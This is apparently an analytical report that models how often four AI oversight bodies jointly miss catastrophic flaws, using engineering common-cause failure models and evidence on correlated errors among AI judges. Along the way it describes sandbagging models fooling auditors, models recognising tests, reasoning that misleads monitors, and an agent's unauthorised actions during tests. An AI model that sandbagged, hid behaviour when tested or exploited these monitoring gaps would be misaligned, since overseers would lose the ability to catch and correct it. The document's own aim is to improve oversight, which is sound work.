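Auditors did much worse when a team set out to defeat them. The UK AI Security Institute led an exercise on sandbagging, which is when a model performs worse on a test than it can. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of the five models were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had found one of the two and wrongly flagged all three benign models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed but still misclassified three of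 the five models.

One miss out of two is a rate of 50%, though Taylor and colleagues warn that results from one team and so few models cannot be used to estimate any detection rate. A model deliberately trained to deceive auditors may also be harder to catch than one that goes wrong by accident. The false alarms matter as much as the miss, because a body could achieve a miss rate of zero by flagging every model. A low miss rate is useful only if the body also clears most safe models.

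More information usually helps, but not always. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), AI models searched the tasks in a scientific benchmark for known flaws. One model found 46% of them from the task definitions alone and 67% when it also had summaries of AI agents' attempts at the tasks. Two of the other four models found fewer flaws with the summaries. Errors in test questions are much simpler than catastrophic flaws, and these percentages leave out errors that nobody has discovered yet, which suggests that the miss rate for catastrophic flaws is higher.

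All these exercises measure how often auditors miss a flaw when they are looking for one, so they leave out the flaws that a body never looks for. Suppose a body examines the areas where 80% of catastrophic flaws occur and misses 20% of the flaws in those areas. It misses 16% of all catastrophic flaws there, plus the 20% that occur elsewhere, for an overall miss rate of 36%. Even if it found every flaw in the areas it examined, it would still miss 20% overall.

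### Problems that outside bodies found in real systems

Testing real systems avoids the artificiality of planted flaws, but nobody knows how many flaws those systems contain. In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI found two new weaknesses that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. At first it thought no attacker could exploit them. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to the product but tested the released version later. It apparently found the weaknesses in that later testing, which would mean that both OpenAI and CAISI missed them before release.

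The UK AI Security Institute had more time and better access than the research organisation FAR.AI when testing OpenAI's systems. From May 2025 until after the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, the institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed and the written reasoning of the company's safety monitors. The institute's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, according to VentureBeat. Nobody designed the two efforts as a comparison, but a miss rate measured under one set of conditions need not hold under the other.

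Other developers and safeguards show the same pattern. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes weaknesses that the two institutes found before and after deployment, one of which led the company to restructure its safeguards. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR found several new vulnerabilities in that system.

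However, a problem found by an outside body is not always one the developer missed. The UK institute recorded two unauthorised actions by GPT-5.6 Sol in its tests, but OpenAI notes that the testers had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. The institute considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

Outside reviewers can also find gaps in a developer's reasoning without testing the model. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind argued that a misaligned AI would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacked at least one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes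 a review in which six people examined the safety case for about a day a week over three months, with little contact with DeepMind.

The reviewers found that the safety case did not define severe harm or specify the system and setting it covered. They also disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and in 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither event involved concealment. The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked dangerous abilities in actual use, and that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.

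This is good evidence that a developer's own review can miss serious gaps in its argument, but it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a catastrophic flaw. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research, and DeepMind had listed some weaknesses itself. Most of the reviewers' concerns were apparent after each had read the document once, at least when they pooled their notes. That suggests some misses take little effort to prevent, though finding a flaw inside the model may take much longer.

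None of these cases yields a miss rate by itself. A developer's miss rate could be estimated from the flaws an outside body finds. If an evaluator found twelve flaws and the developer already knew about nine of them, the developer's miss rate would be about 25%. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how many of these flaws they already knew about. Even if they did, the estimate would probably be too low, because the list would leave out flaws that both sides missed. Published cases, on the other hand, may make developers seem to miss more than they do, because a discovery makes a better announcement than a test that found nothing new.

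An oversight body is certain to miss a danger if it tests the model too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this conclusion because it evaluates models for developers and wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Still, an outside body that first sees a model shortly before release cannot flag a danger in time if it has already caused harm inside the company.

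### A comparison with corporate fraud

Financial auditing is much older than AI auditing and has far more cases to study. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of frauds at large American companies come to light in normal times. The estimate comes from comparing former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with other companies. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to change auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, which exposed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

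Auditors, regulators, journalists and employees together miss the remaining two thirds, so each group alone must miss at least that share. The miss rate may be lower for AI, because fraudsters deceive their auditors, while most AI flaws are probably accidental. But it could also be higher, because financial auditors have established standards and extensive access to company records. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than corporate accounts do.

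### How the miss rate changes the result

Most of the measured rates are well above 20%, so the reference case looks optimistic, although none comes from a real oversight body searching for a catastrophic flaw. The table below therefore shows the result for four bodies when each body's miss rate is 5%, 20% or 50%. All three rates and the β of 0.1 are assumptions.

| Miss rate of each body | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate at β = 0.1 | Increase due to sharing | Relative cut from 4th body at β = 0.1 |
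|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0006% | 0.50% | 800 times | 2% |
| 20% | 0.16% | 2.11% | 13 times | 19% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 9.8% | 1.6 times | 35% |

A shared cause of misses matters most when each body has a low miss rate. If four bodies each miss 5% of flaws, they would almost never all miss the same one by coincidence, so nearly every joint miss comes from the shared cause. At a miss rate of 50%, coincidences are common and the shared cause adds relatively little. When the miss rate Q is low, the joint miss rate is close to its floor of βQ, which is β/Q³ times the rate of Q⁴ expected from independent bodies. That ratio is 800 when Q is 5%.

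At a β of 0.1, a fourth body cuts the joint miss rate by 2% if each body has a miss rate of 5%, and by 35% if each has a miss rate of 50%. If the bodies failed independently, the cut would instead shrink as the miss rate rose, from 95% to 50%. Out of 10,000 catastrophic flaws, the fourth body catches about one that the others missed when all four have a miss rate of 5%, 50 when the rate is 20%, and about 530 when it is 50%. If real miss rates are closer to those in the auditing games, the argument for a fourth body is therefore stronger than the reference case implies, even though the four together miss many more flaws.

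Improving every body lowers the joint miss rate much less when the bodies share a cause of failure than when they are independent. Reducing all four miss rates from 20% to 5% would make the joint miss rate 256 times lower if the bodies were independent, but only about four times lower at a β of 0.1. The fourfold reduction also requires shared misses to fall by the same proportion as the others. If better testing reached the 5% rate by removing only the misses that each body makes by itself, the shared cause would still make all four bodies miss 2% of flaws. Those flaws would be 40% of each body's misses, so β would rise from 0.1 to 0.4, and the joint miss rate would fall only from 2.11% to 2.00%.

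## What values of beta are plausible

The worked examples assume a β of 0.1, and no study has measured β for AI oversight bodies. Two kinds of indirect evidence help narrow it down. Safety engineers have been estimating β for valves, sensors and other equipment since the 1970s, and since 2025 several research groups have measured how often different AI models make the same mistakes.

### How engineers set β

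Rausand explains that engineers can estimate β from observed failures, a checklist or expert judgement. Observed failures are the most direct evidence, but failures with a shared cause are rare, so a single site seldom has enough of them for a reliable estimate.

The checklist in the IEC 61508 standard has about 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the components are physically separate, whether they use different technology and whether they have different maintenance staff. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into β. The result is between 0.5% and 5% for logic solvers, the computers that decide whether to trigger a safety action. It is between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements, such as the valves that carry the action out. The checklist therefore cannot give a β above 0.1.

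Other methods rely more openly on judgement. The UK nuclear industry scores eight factors, including separation, diversity and safety culture, and combines the scores using weights. Rausand notes that shared failures are too rare to establish statistically how each factor affects β. An older method (Humphreys, 1987) also weights eight factors by expert judgement and can give a β from 0.01% to 30%.

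Field data suggest that the usual values are too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Of the 795 dangerous failures that automatic checks had not detected, 211 (27%) were part of an event with a shared cause. From these records the researchers suggest a β of 0.11 to 0.20, depending on the type of equipment. That is two to four times the 0.05 to 0.07 in the data handbook they used for comparison.

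The raw 27% can only be converted roughly to a β, because the beta-factor model treats every shared failure as disabling the whole group, while real events often disable only part of it. The installations also differed greatly, with some having no shared failures for certain types of equipment and others having far more than expected. Jones gives a rule of thumb for engineered systems in general that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures.

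### Whether engineering values carry over to oversight bodies

One reason to expect a lower β for oversight is that engineering values mostly describe groups of identical components. Four valves of the same make, serviced by the same crew, have far more in common than a company, a contractor, a government institute and a regulator, which have different staff, employers and legal powers. Jones recommends this kind of diversity to reduce common causes of failure, along with avoiding shared control, power or location.

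However, physical equipment also wears out, usually one component at a time. Oversight bodies have no equivalent of wear. They miss risks because of gaps in what they test, how they test it and what they know. These gaps are closer to what Hauge and colleagues call systematic failures, which are errors in specification, design or procedure that can each affect many components. Suppose that half of a valve's failures are due to wear and that none of those are shared. A β of 0.1 for all its failures then means a β of 0.2 for the other half, which is the better comparison for oversight bodies.

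Physical separation also prevents fewer shared failures in oversight than in equipment. In *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability*, Jones distinguishes common event failures, which have a single external cause such as a fire, from common mode failures, in which systems fail in the same way for the same reason, such as a design defect, though possibly at different times. Many of the checklist questions are about factors such as physical separation, temperature and humidity, which matter most for common event failures. But the shared misses of oversight bodies are mostly common mode failures. For example, moving two evaluators to different cities would not fix a blind spot in a test they both use.

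Engineers can also find and repair shared faults by testing equipment regularly. But if all four oversight bodies miss a flaw, they may not learn about it until it causes harm, so the shared cause of the miss can persist through many releases. An AI model may also behave differently during a test, unlike a gas leak, which behaves the same whether or not a detector is present.

Values of beta from engineering are more likely to be too low for AI oversight than too high, so Jones's figure of a tenth is better used as the lower end of a central range than as its midpoint.

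### Shared mistakes among AI reviewers

Oversight bodies increasingly use AI systems as reviewers, since one evaluation can produce thousands of conversations. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes it as common practice to have a language model monitor an AI agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Developers often build these monitors from their own internal models, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). UK AISI has used a monitor to look for cheating by models in its own evaluations, and warns that the monitor may have missed some cases. A regulator who reads a developer's test results relies indirectly on the developer's AI reviewers. If all these reviewers overlook the same things, they are a shared cause of missed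 risks across oversight bodies.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If both models chose a wrong answer at random on a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they had different designs and developers.

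The 60% covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a β. It doesn't measure how often a second model errs when the first one does, which is what matters for oversight. Agreement between wrong answers is also informative only when more than one wrong answer is possible. A body that misses a flaw can give only one wrong answer, that there is no flaw, so two bodies that both miss it always agree, even if their failures are independent.

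The two quantities differed widely in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on questions about the Colombian legal system. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Yet all 15 failed on only 1.6% of the questions, while the best single model failed on 9.5%, so failures common to all 15 made up at most 17% of any one model's errors. That figure may be too low for oversight, because one of 15 models can pick the right option by luck, and finding a real flaw by luck is much harder.

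*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models are with a metric, CAPA, that adjusts for their accuracy. The adjustment is needed because two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. CAPA is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 0 if two models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 if they always agree. CAPA rose as models became more capable, which means their mistakes became more alike.

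CAPA also isn't a β, because it counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. But the trend suggests that β for AI reviewers is increasing.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. A reviewer from the same family as the model under review may be similarly lenient, and every oversight body that uses that reviewer would share the leniency.

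Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures something closer to the quantity needed. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, by the effective-number formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander use for auditors. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas we would expect fewer than one such item if the judges were independent.

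These figures give two estimates of β that differ by a factor of three. In the beta-factor model, the correlation between two judges, β(1 − q), equals β(1 − Q)/(1 − βQ), where Q is each judge's total error rate and q is its error rate when the shared cause is absent. A correlation of 0.39 and an average total error rate of 32.5% therefore give a β of 0.49. With that β, the shared cause would be present for about 16% of items, and all nine judges would be wrong on roughly 158 of the 1,000, but they were actually all wrong on 51. If all 51 had a shared cause, that cause was present for 5.1% of items, and dividing by the 32.5% error rate gives a β of 0.16.

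The value from pairs is higher because it includes causes that mislead some judges but not others. A value for four judges would probably lie between the two. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof that correlations between pairs cannot establish how often all the judges are wrong at once. Even the 0.16 is not a β for oversight, because judging how two sentences relate is very different from searching a model for a catastrophic flaw. Human annotators also disagreed on some of Kohli's items, so the "wrong" answer was sometimes reasonable.

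The most recent evidence comes from current frontier models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right about 92% of the time. But when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate for independent judges. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. On a second set of examples, about safety, the correlation was 0.60.

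As in Kohli's data, estimates from pairs overstate how often larger groups fail together. Hossain and colleagues added three Gemini models to make a group of six, whose average error rate was 11% and average correlation was 0.44. That correlation corresponds to a β of 0.47. At least five of the six models were wrong on 14 of 400 examples, or 3.5%, so errors common to all six were at most about a third of the average model's errors.

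Using a different kind of model greatly reduced the overlap in errors. Errors by a frontier model and by a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download) had a correlation of only 0.07 on the main set of examples and 0.17 on the safety set. The small models were much less accurate on the main set, so the gain in independence came with a higher miss rate.

A different design does not always help, though. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge that marks work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors.

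Other evidence supports a lower β. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges often disagreed about whether the same output was safe. The judges were more reliable on overt harms, such as violence, than on unsafe financial advice. Disagreement can lower the joint miss rate, since one flag is enough to catch a flaw. But some of the disagreement may be false alarms, which don't help catch real flaws.

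### Causes that could reach every body at once

Rausand describes the search for shared causes as a search for similarities, such as the same software, procedures, staff or environment. The four oversight bodies share several such features besides their AI reviewers.

**Oversight bodies may use the same tests.** UK AISI has developed an evaluation toolkit called Inspect, and in June 2026 it released more of the software behind its evaluations. It has also agreed to work with Australia's institute on best practice in evaluation. Sharing good tests should lower each body's miss rate, but every body may then miss a danger the tests leave out. Developers can also use public tests to train and adjust their models, so a model may do well on them while the underlying flaw remains.

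Outside bodies can fail together because they depend on the same developer for access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Hauge and colleagues describe a comparable case in which several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. All of them drew hydraulic power from one unit, which probably had air in its lines after a recent overhaul. They say engineers should ideally model a shared component like this as a separate source of failure instead of including it in β.

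Limited access alone affects three of the four bodies, all except the developer. A release date affects all four, and so does a mistake in the developer's records if the others rely on them. Placing independent evaluators inside the company, as monika_j and Hobbhahn propose, would ease the limits on access, but they would still depend on the developer's cooperation.

**Reliance on visible reasoning.** Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and reviewers read it for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes this as a promising way to oversee AI but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. A model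 whose reasoning looked harmless could mislead the developer, the evaluators and the institute alike, and the regulator would then read their reassuring results.

**Models that recognise tests.** OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model could mislead any body that relies on tests. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, so the developer may see behaviour that a test would not reveal.

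The last two causes may be getting worse. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) describes how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. UK AISI's December report then found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. If the two causes are getting worse, a β estimated from today's models would be too low for later ones.

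These causes can produce a substantial β even if each is rare. Suppose each of the four is present for just 1% of catastrophic flaws, independently of the others, and makes every body miss the flaw. At least one is then present for 3.9% of flaws. With a miss rate of 20%, β is 0.2. If each cause were present for 2.6% of flaws, β would be 0.5.

### Judgement: a central range of 0.1 to 0.3

The values in the table below are judgements based on this evidence, not measurements. The 20% miss rate is again an assumption.

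| β | Judgement | Joint miss rate of four bodies | Relative cut from 4th body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Optimistic | 1.13% | 33% |
| 0.1 | Central, low end | 2.11% | 19% |
| 0.2 | Central, middle | 4.07% | 8% |
| 0.3 | Central, high end | 6.05% | 4% |
| 0.5 | Pessimistic | 10.0% | 1% |

The central range starts at Jones's figure of 0.1 and includes all the values that Hauge and colleagues suggest for oil and gas equipment. It also fits the AI reviewers reasonably well when beta is estimated from errors that the whole group made. Kohli's data give 0.16 for nine judges, and Hossain and colleagues' data give at most about 0.3 for six. These figures could be too low for a group of four, because four judges are all wrong at least as often as a larger group that includes them.

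A β of 0.05 is plausible if the four bodies work differently. For example, one might examine a model's internal workings, another might rely on human experts, and a third might test how the model behaves in ordinary use. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators contain about twice as many effective votes as the panel of AI judges, so bodies that rely more on people may share fewer misses. But 0.05 is also the handbook value for several types of equipment whose β in the field was 0.11 or more, which is a reason not to treat it as the expected case.

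The pessimistic value of 0.5 would be reasonable if all four bodies relied on similar frontier models as reviewers, because the correlations between pairs of such models correspond to a β of about 0.5 or 0.6. It would also be reasonable if models hid dangerous behaviour whenever they recognised a test, and β could be close to 1 for flaws hidden this way. The case for a value above 0.5 across *all* catastrophic flaws is weaker, because many flaws, such as a safeguard that a determined user can bypass, do not depend on the model deceiving anyone.

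None of these values accounts for flaws that are hard for anyone to find. Bodies can miss such flaws together even if they share no tests, tools or sources of information.

### Averaging over uncertain values

β could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5. The expected joint miss rate is the average of the joint miss rates for each possible β, weighted by how likely each β is. Calculating a single rate from a β in the middle of the range can give a badly misleading answer, depending on how one chooses the middle.

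Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.5. The joint miss rate of four bodies is 0.35% at the lower value and 10.0% at the higher one, so the expected rate is about 5.2%, nearly all of it from the higher value. Someone who thought in orders of magnitude might instead use the geometric mean of the two values, about 0.07. That would give a joint miss rate of 1.5%, less than a third of the correct answer.

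Averaging the number of equivalent independent bodies causes a similar error. Four bodies are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones in the good case and 1.4 in the bad case, or about 2.5 on average, which would give a joint miss rate of 1.9%. Averaging β is much more accurate. The mean of 0.01 and 0.5 is 0.255, which also gives about 5.2%, because the joint miss rate of four bodies is nearly proportional to β except when β is very small.

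We can apply the same method to the five values in the table. If we further assume that each is equally likely, the expected joint miss rate of four bodies is 4.7%, about 29 times the rate for independent bodies. The pessimistic value accounts for 43% of that rate, although it has a fifth of the weight. Even someone who is fairly confident that β is low should therefore consider how likely the pessimistic case is.

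The relative cut from a fourth body has to be calculated from the averaged joint miss rates. With the same equal weights, the expected rate falls from 5.0% with three bodies to 4.7% with four, a relative cut of 7%. Averaging the five relative cuts in the table gives 13%, which is too high because a fourth body makes its biggest relative cuts when β is low and few flaws get past the first three.

Experience would also change the weights. Suppose again that β is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.5, and that investigators discover a flaw that all four bodies missed. Such a miss is about 28 times as likely if β is 0.5 as if it is 0.01, so the probability that β is 0.5 rises from 50% to 97%. A single confirmed miss should therefore greatly reduce confidence that the four bodies fail independently.

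## Bodies of unequal skill and causes shared by only some of them

The calculations so far assume that all four bodies are equally good at finding flaws and that a shared cause makes all of them miss. Neither assumption is likely to hold when the developer has the model's weights and the regulator has only a summary of the developer's tests.

### Unequal miss rates

Suppose the developer misses 10% of catastrophic flaws, the evaluators and the institute 20% each, and the regulator 50%. These assumed rates reflect how much each body can see. If the four fail independently, 0.2% of catastrophic flaws get past all four (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5).

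Now suppose that a cause which makes all four bodies miss is present for 1% of flaws, again an assumption. When it is absent, a body with a total miss rate of Q misses with probability (Q − 0.01)/0.99. That is 9.1% for the developer, 19.2% for the evaluators and the institute, and 49.5% for the regulator. The joint miss rate is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091 × 0.192 × 0.192 × 0.495 = 1.16%,

nearly six times the rate under independence.

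A single β cannot describe this case, because the shared cause accounts for a tenth of the developer's misses, a twentieth of the evaluators' and the institute's, and a fiftieth of the regulator's. Setting β to 0.1 for every body would be contradictory, since the cause would have to be present for 1% of flaws to account for a tenth of the developer's misses, but for 5% to account for a tenth of the regulator's. When bodies differ in skill, it is simpler to start from c, the probability that the shared cause is present.

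The probability that the shared cause is present cannot exceed the miss rate of the best body, which here is the developer's 10%. The developer misses every flaw for which the cause is present, so if the cause were present for 15% of flaws, the developer would miss at least 15%. At the limit of 10%, all of the developer's misses come from the shared cause, and the other three bodies catch none of the flaws it misses. The joint miss rate also cannot exceed the best body's miss rate, however much the bodies share, because any flaw that all of them miss is one the best body misses.

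The regulator's relative cut depends on when it joins.

| Bodies already in place | Joint miss rate before the regulator joins | Joint miss rate after | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10% | 5.45% | 45% |
| Developer, evaluators | 2.73% | 1.85% | 32% |
| Developer, evaluators, institute | 1.33% | 1.16% | 13% |

Under independence, the cut would be 50% in every row. The order in which the bodies are added changes how much of the reduction each one seems to contribute, but not the final joint miss rate of 1.16%. A strong body also looks weaker when it is added last. The developer catches 90% of all flaws, but it would cut the joint miss rate by 59% if it joined after the other three. As in the reference case, the shared cause has much less effect on the number of flaws the last body catches. Out of 10,000 flaws, the regulator catches 17 that the other three missed, compared with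 20 under independence.

Engineers often avoid this calculation by using a shortcut. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe one that replaces components' different failure rates with their geometric mean and then applies the beta-factor model as usual. They warn that the result may be unrealistic unless the rates are of the same order of magnitude. Here the geometric mean is 21%, and a β of 0.1 gives a joint miss rate of 2.25%, almost twice the correct figure. With more extreme rates, the shortcut gives an impossible answer. If the developer missed 1% of flaws and the others 50% each, the shortcut would put the floor on the joint miss rate at 1.9%, even though the developer alone would miss only 1%.

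Another approach is to treat the body that differs from the others as independent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally does this in its models of nuclear plants, because its common-cause models assume that every component in a group is equally reliable. For example, it usually puts a plant's emergency diesel generators in one group and the different diesels that serve as backup in a total blackout in another. The NRC's handbook says that this underestimates the risk, since both kinds of generator may share maintenance practices and an environment. Treating the regulator as independent of the other three would give a joint miss rate of 0.67% instead of 1.16%.

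### Models in which a cause can affect some bodies and not others

Nuclear engineers have several models in which one cause can disable two or three components out of four. Suppose investigators examined 1,000 flaws, of which each of four bodies missed 200, and traced every miss to a single cause. The cause affected one body in 480 cases, two in 60, three in 40 and all four in 20. These invented numbers account for all 800 misses (480 + 2 × 60 + 3 × 40 + 4 × 20 = 800). If the bodies are equally exposed, the three main models describe these numbers as follows.

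| Model | Parameter | Meaning for four bodies | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic parameter | Q₁ | Probability of a cause that affects only one particular body | 12% |
| | Q₂ | The same for a particular pair | 1% |
| | Q₃ | The same for a particular trio | 1% |
| | Q₄ | The same for all four | 2% |
| Multiple Greek letter | b | Share of one body's misses whose cause affects at least one other body | 0.4 |
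| | γ | Share of those whose cause affects at least two others | 0.625 |
| | δ | Share of those whose cause affects all three others | 0.4 |
| Alpha factor | α₁ to α₄ | Share of all cases in which the cause affects exactly one, two, three or four bodies | 80%, 10%, 6.7%, 3.3% |

Each body belongs to three of the six possible pairs and three of the four possible trios, so its total miss rate in the basic parameter model is Q₁ + 3Q₂ + 3Q₃ + Q₄, or 20%.

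Engineers normally write β for the parameter called b here, which counts any cause that affects at least one other body. But the β used so far counts only causes that affect every body, and it equals b × γ × δ, or 0.1. If γ and δ are both 1, every shared cause affects all four bodies, and the multiple Greek letter model becomes the beta-factor model.

The alpha factors count a cause once, however many bodies it affects, so they look smaller. An α₄ of 3.3% corresponds to a β of 0.1, because each of the 20 cases that affected all four bodies produced four misses. The NRC uses the alpha factor model in its own plant models because it can calculate the parameters directly from counts of events. Nobody has such counts for AI oversight, and an early estimate of α₄ would probably be too low, because flaws that all four bodies miss take the longest to discover.

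Rausand and Lundteigen also describe a simpler correction, from Per Hokstad's multiple beta-factor model. It multiplies a β estimated from pairs of components by a factor that depends on the group's size. When one working component is enough, the factor is 1 for two components, 0.5 for three, 0.3 for four and 0.15 for six. The factors rest on expert judgement, including an assumption that a cause that has disabled two components has a 50% chance of disabling a third. If the reference case's β of 0.1 came from pairs, the correction would lower the floor for four bodies from 2% to 0.6%.

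That correction may be too large for oversight bodies that rely on AI reviewers. In Kohli's study of nine AI judges, the β estimated from errors that all nine made was about a third of the β estimated from pairs. Hokstad's factor is only 0.15 for six components and would presumably be lower for nine. When the judges shared an error, all nine therefore made it more often than engineers would expect from equipment.

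All these models keep the symmetry assumption, so they treat the developer and the evaluators as exactly as likely to share a cause of failure as the developer and the regulator. *A general cause based methodology for analysis of common cause and dependent failures* (O'Connor and Mosleh, 2016) criticises the popular models for being restricted to identical components and for ignoring a particular system's defences. It proposes modelling the causes themselves. Rausand's slides give an example with two pressure sensors, which can both miss high pressure because solids have plugged their shared pipe connection or because someone calibrated both wrongly. The calculation includes each cause separately, along with the components it affects, and the same method works for oversight bodies.

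### Two groups, each with its own shared cause

Return to the reference case, in which every body misses 20% of flaws, and suppose there are three shared causes:

- A cause present for 1% of flaws makes all four bodies miss.
- A cause present for 5% of flaws makes the developer and the evaluators miss, because the developer supplies the evaluators' access and test set-up.
- A cause present for another 5% makes the institute and the regulator miss, because the regulator relies on the institute's tests.

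The three causes occur independently of one another, and their probabilities are assumptions. Each body is exposed to two of them. It catches a flaw only if both are absent and it does not miss for its own reasons, so

0.8 = 0.99 × 0.95 × (1 − r),

where r is the probability of missing for its own reasons. This gives an r of 14.9%.

When the cause that affects everyone is absent, the developer and the evaluators can still both miss a flaw, either because of the cause only they share or by coincidence, with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.149², or 7.1%. Their joint miss rate is therefore 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.071, or 8.0%. The developer and the institute share only the 1% cause. When it is absent, each misses 19.2% of flaws independently, so their joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.192², or 4.6%.

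| Bodies, in the order they join | Joint miss rate | Relative cut from the last to join |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20% | – |
| Developer, evaluators | 8.0% | 60% |
| Developer, evaluators, institute | 2.4% | 71% |
| Developer, institute | 4.6% | 77% |
| Developer, institute, evaluators | 2.4% | 49% |
| All four, with the regulator last | 1.5% | 36% |

How much a body adds depends on which bodies are already there. Out of 10,000 flaws, the evaluators catch 1,195 that the developer missed if they join second, but only 230 that both the developer and the institute missed if they join third. A government that could add only one outside body would do better to choose the institute, even though the evaluators are just as good as the institute at finding flaws.

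In the beta-factor model, each added body makes a smaller relative cut than the one before it, but here a later body can make a bigger one. The institute, added third, makes a bigger relative cut than the evaluators, added second, because it is the first body from outside the developer's group. If a second evaluator with the same set-up joined instead of the institute, the joint miss rate would fall only from 8.0% to 6.3%.

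The cause that affects all the bodies accounts for 1 percentage point of the final 1.5% joint miss rate. About half of the rest comes from flaws where both of the 5% causes are present, and most of the remainder comes from flaws where only one is present and the two bodies it doesn't affect miss by coincidence. A beta-factor model that counted only the 1% cause would have a β of 0.05 and give a joint miss rate of 1.13%, which is too low.

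Estimating β from pairs of bodies overstates it by an amount that depends on the pair. The developer and the evaluators miss together often enough to suggest a β of 0.30, which would put the joint miss rate for all four bodies at 6.0%, four times the correct figure. Averaging the joint miss rates of all six pairs gives a β of about 0.14 and a four-body joint miss rate of 2.8%, still nearly twice the correct figure.

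### How well the groups match real arrangements

Some engineering evidence suggests that shared causes are much less likely to cross between groups than to stay within one. The NRC reviewed 341 common-cause events at nuclear plants from 1989 to 2021 and found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. In the example above, the 1% cause makes up a similar share, one eleventh, of the total probability of the three shared causes. The NRC calls its review preliminary, and it may have missed some events that crossed between units because it records events separately for each unit.

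Components with different designs can still belong to the same group if they share a cause of failure. In 1998, the packing that seals the shaft failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee. Both types of pump had similar seals. Two oversight bodies with different staff and legal powers could likewise fail together if they score their tests with the same software.

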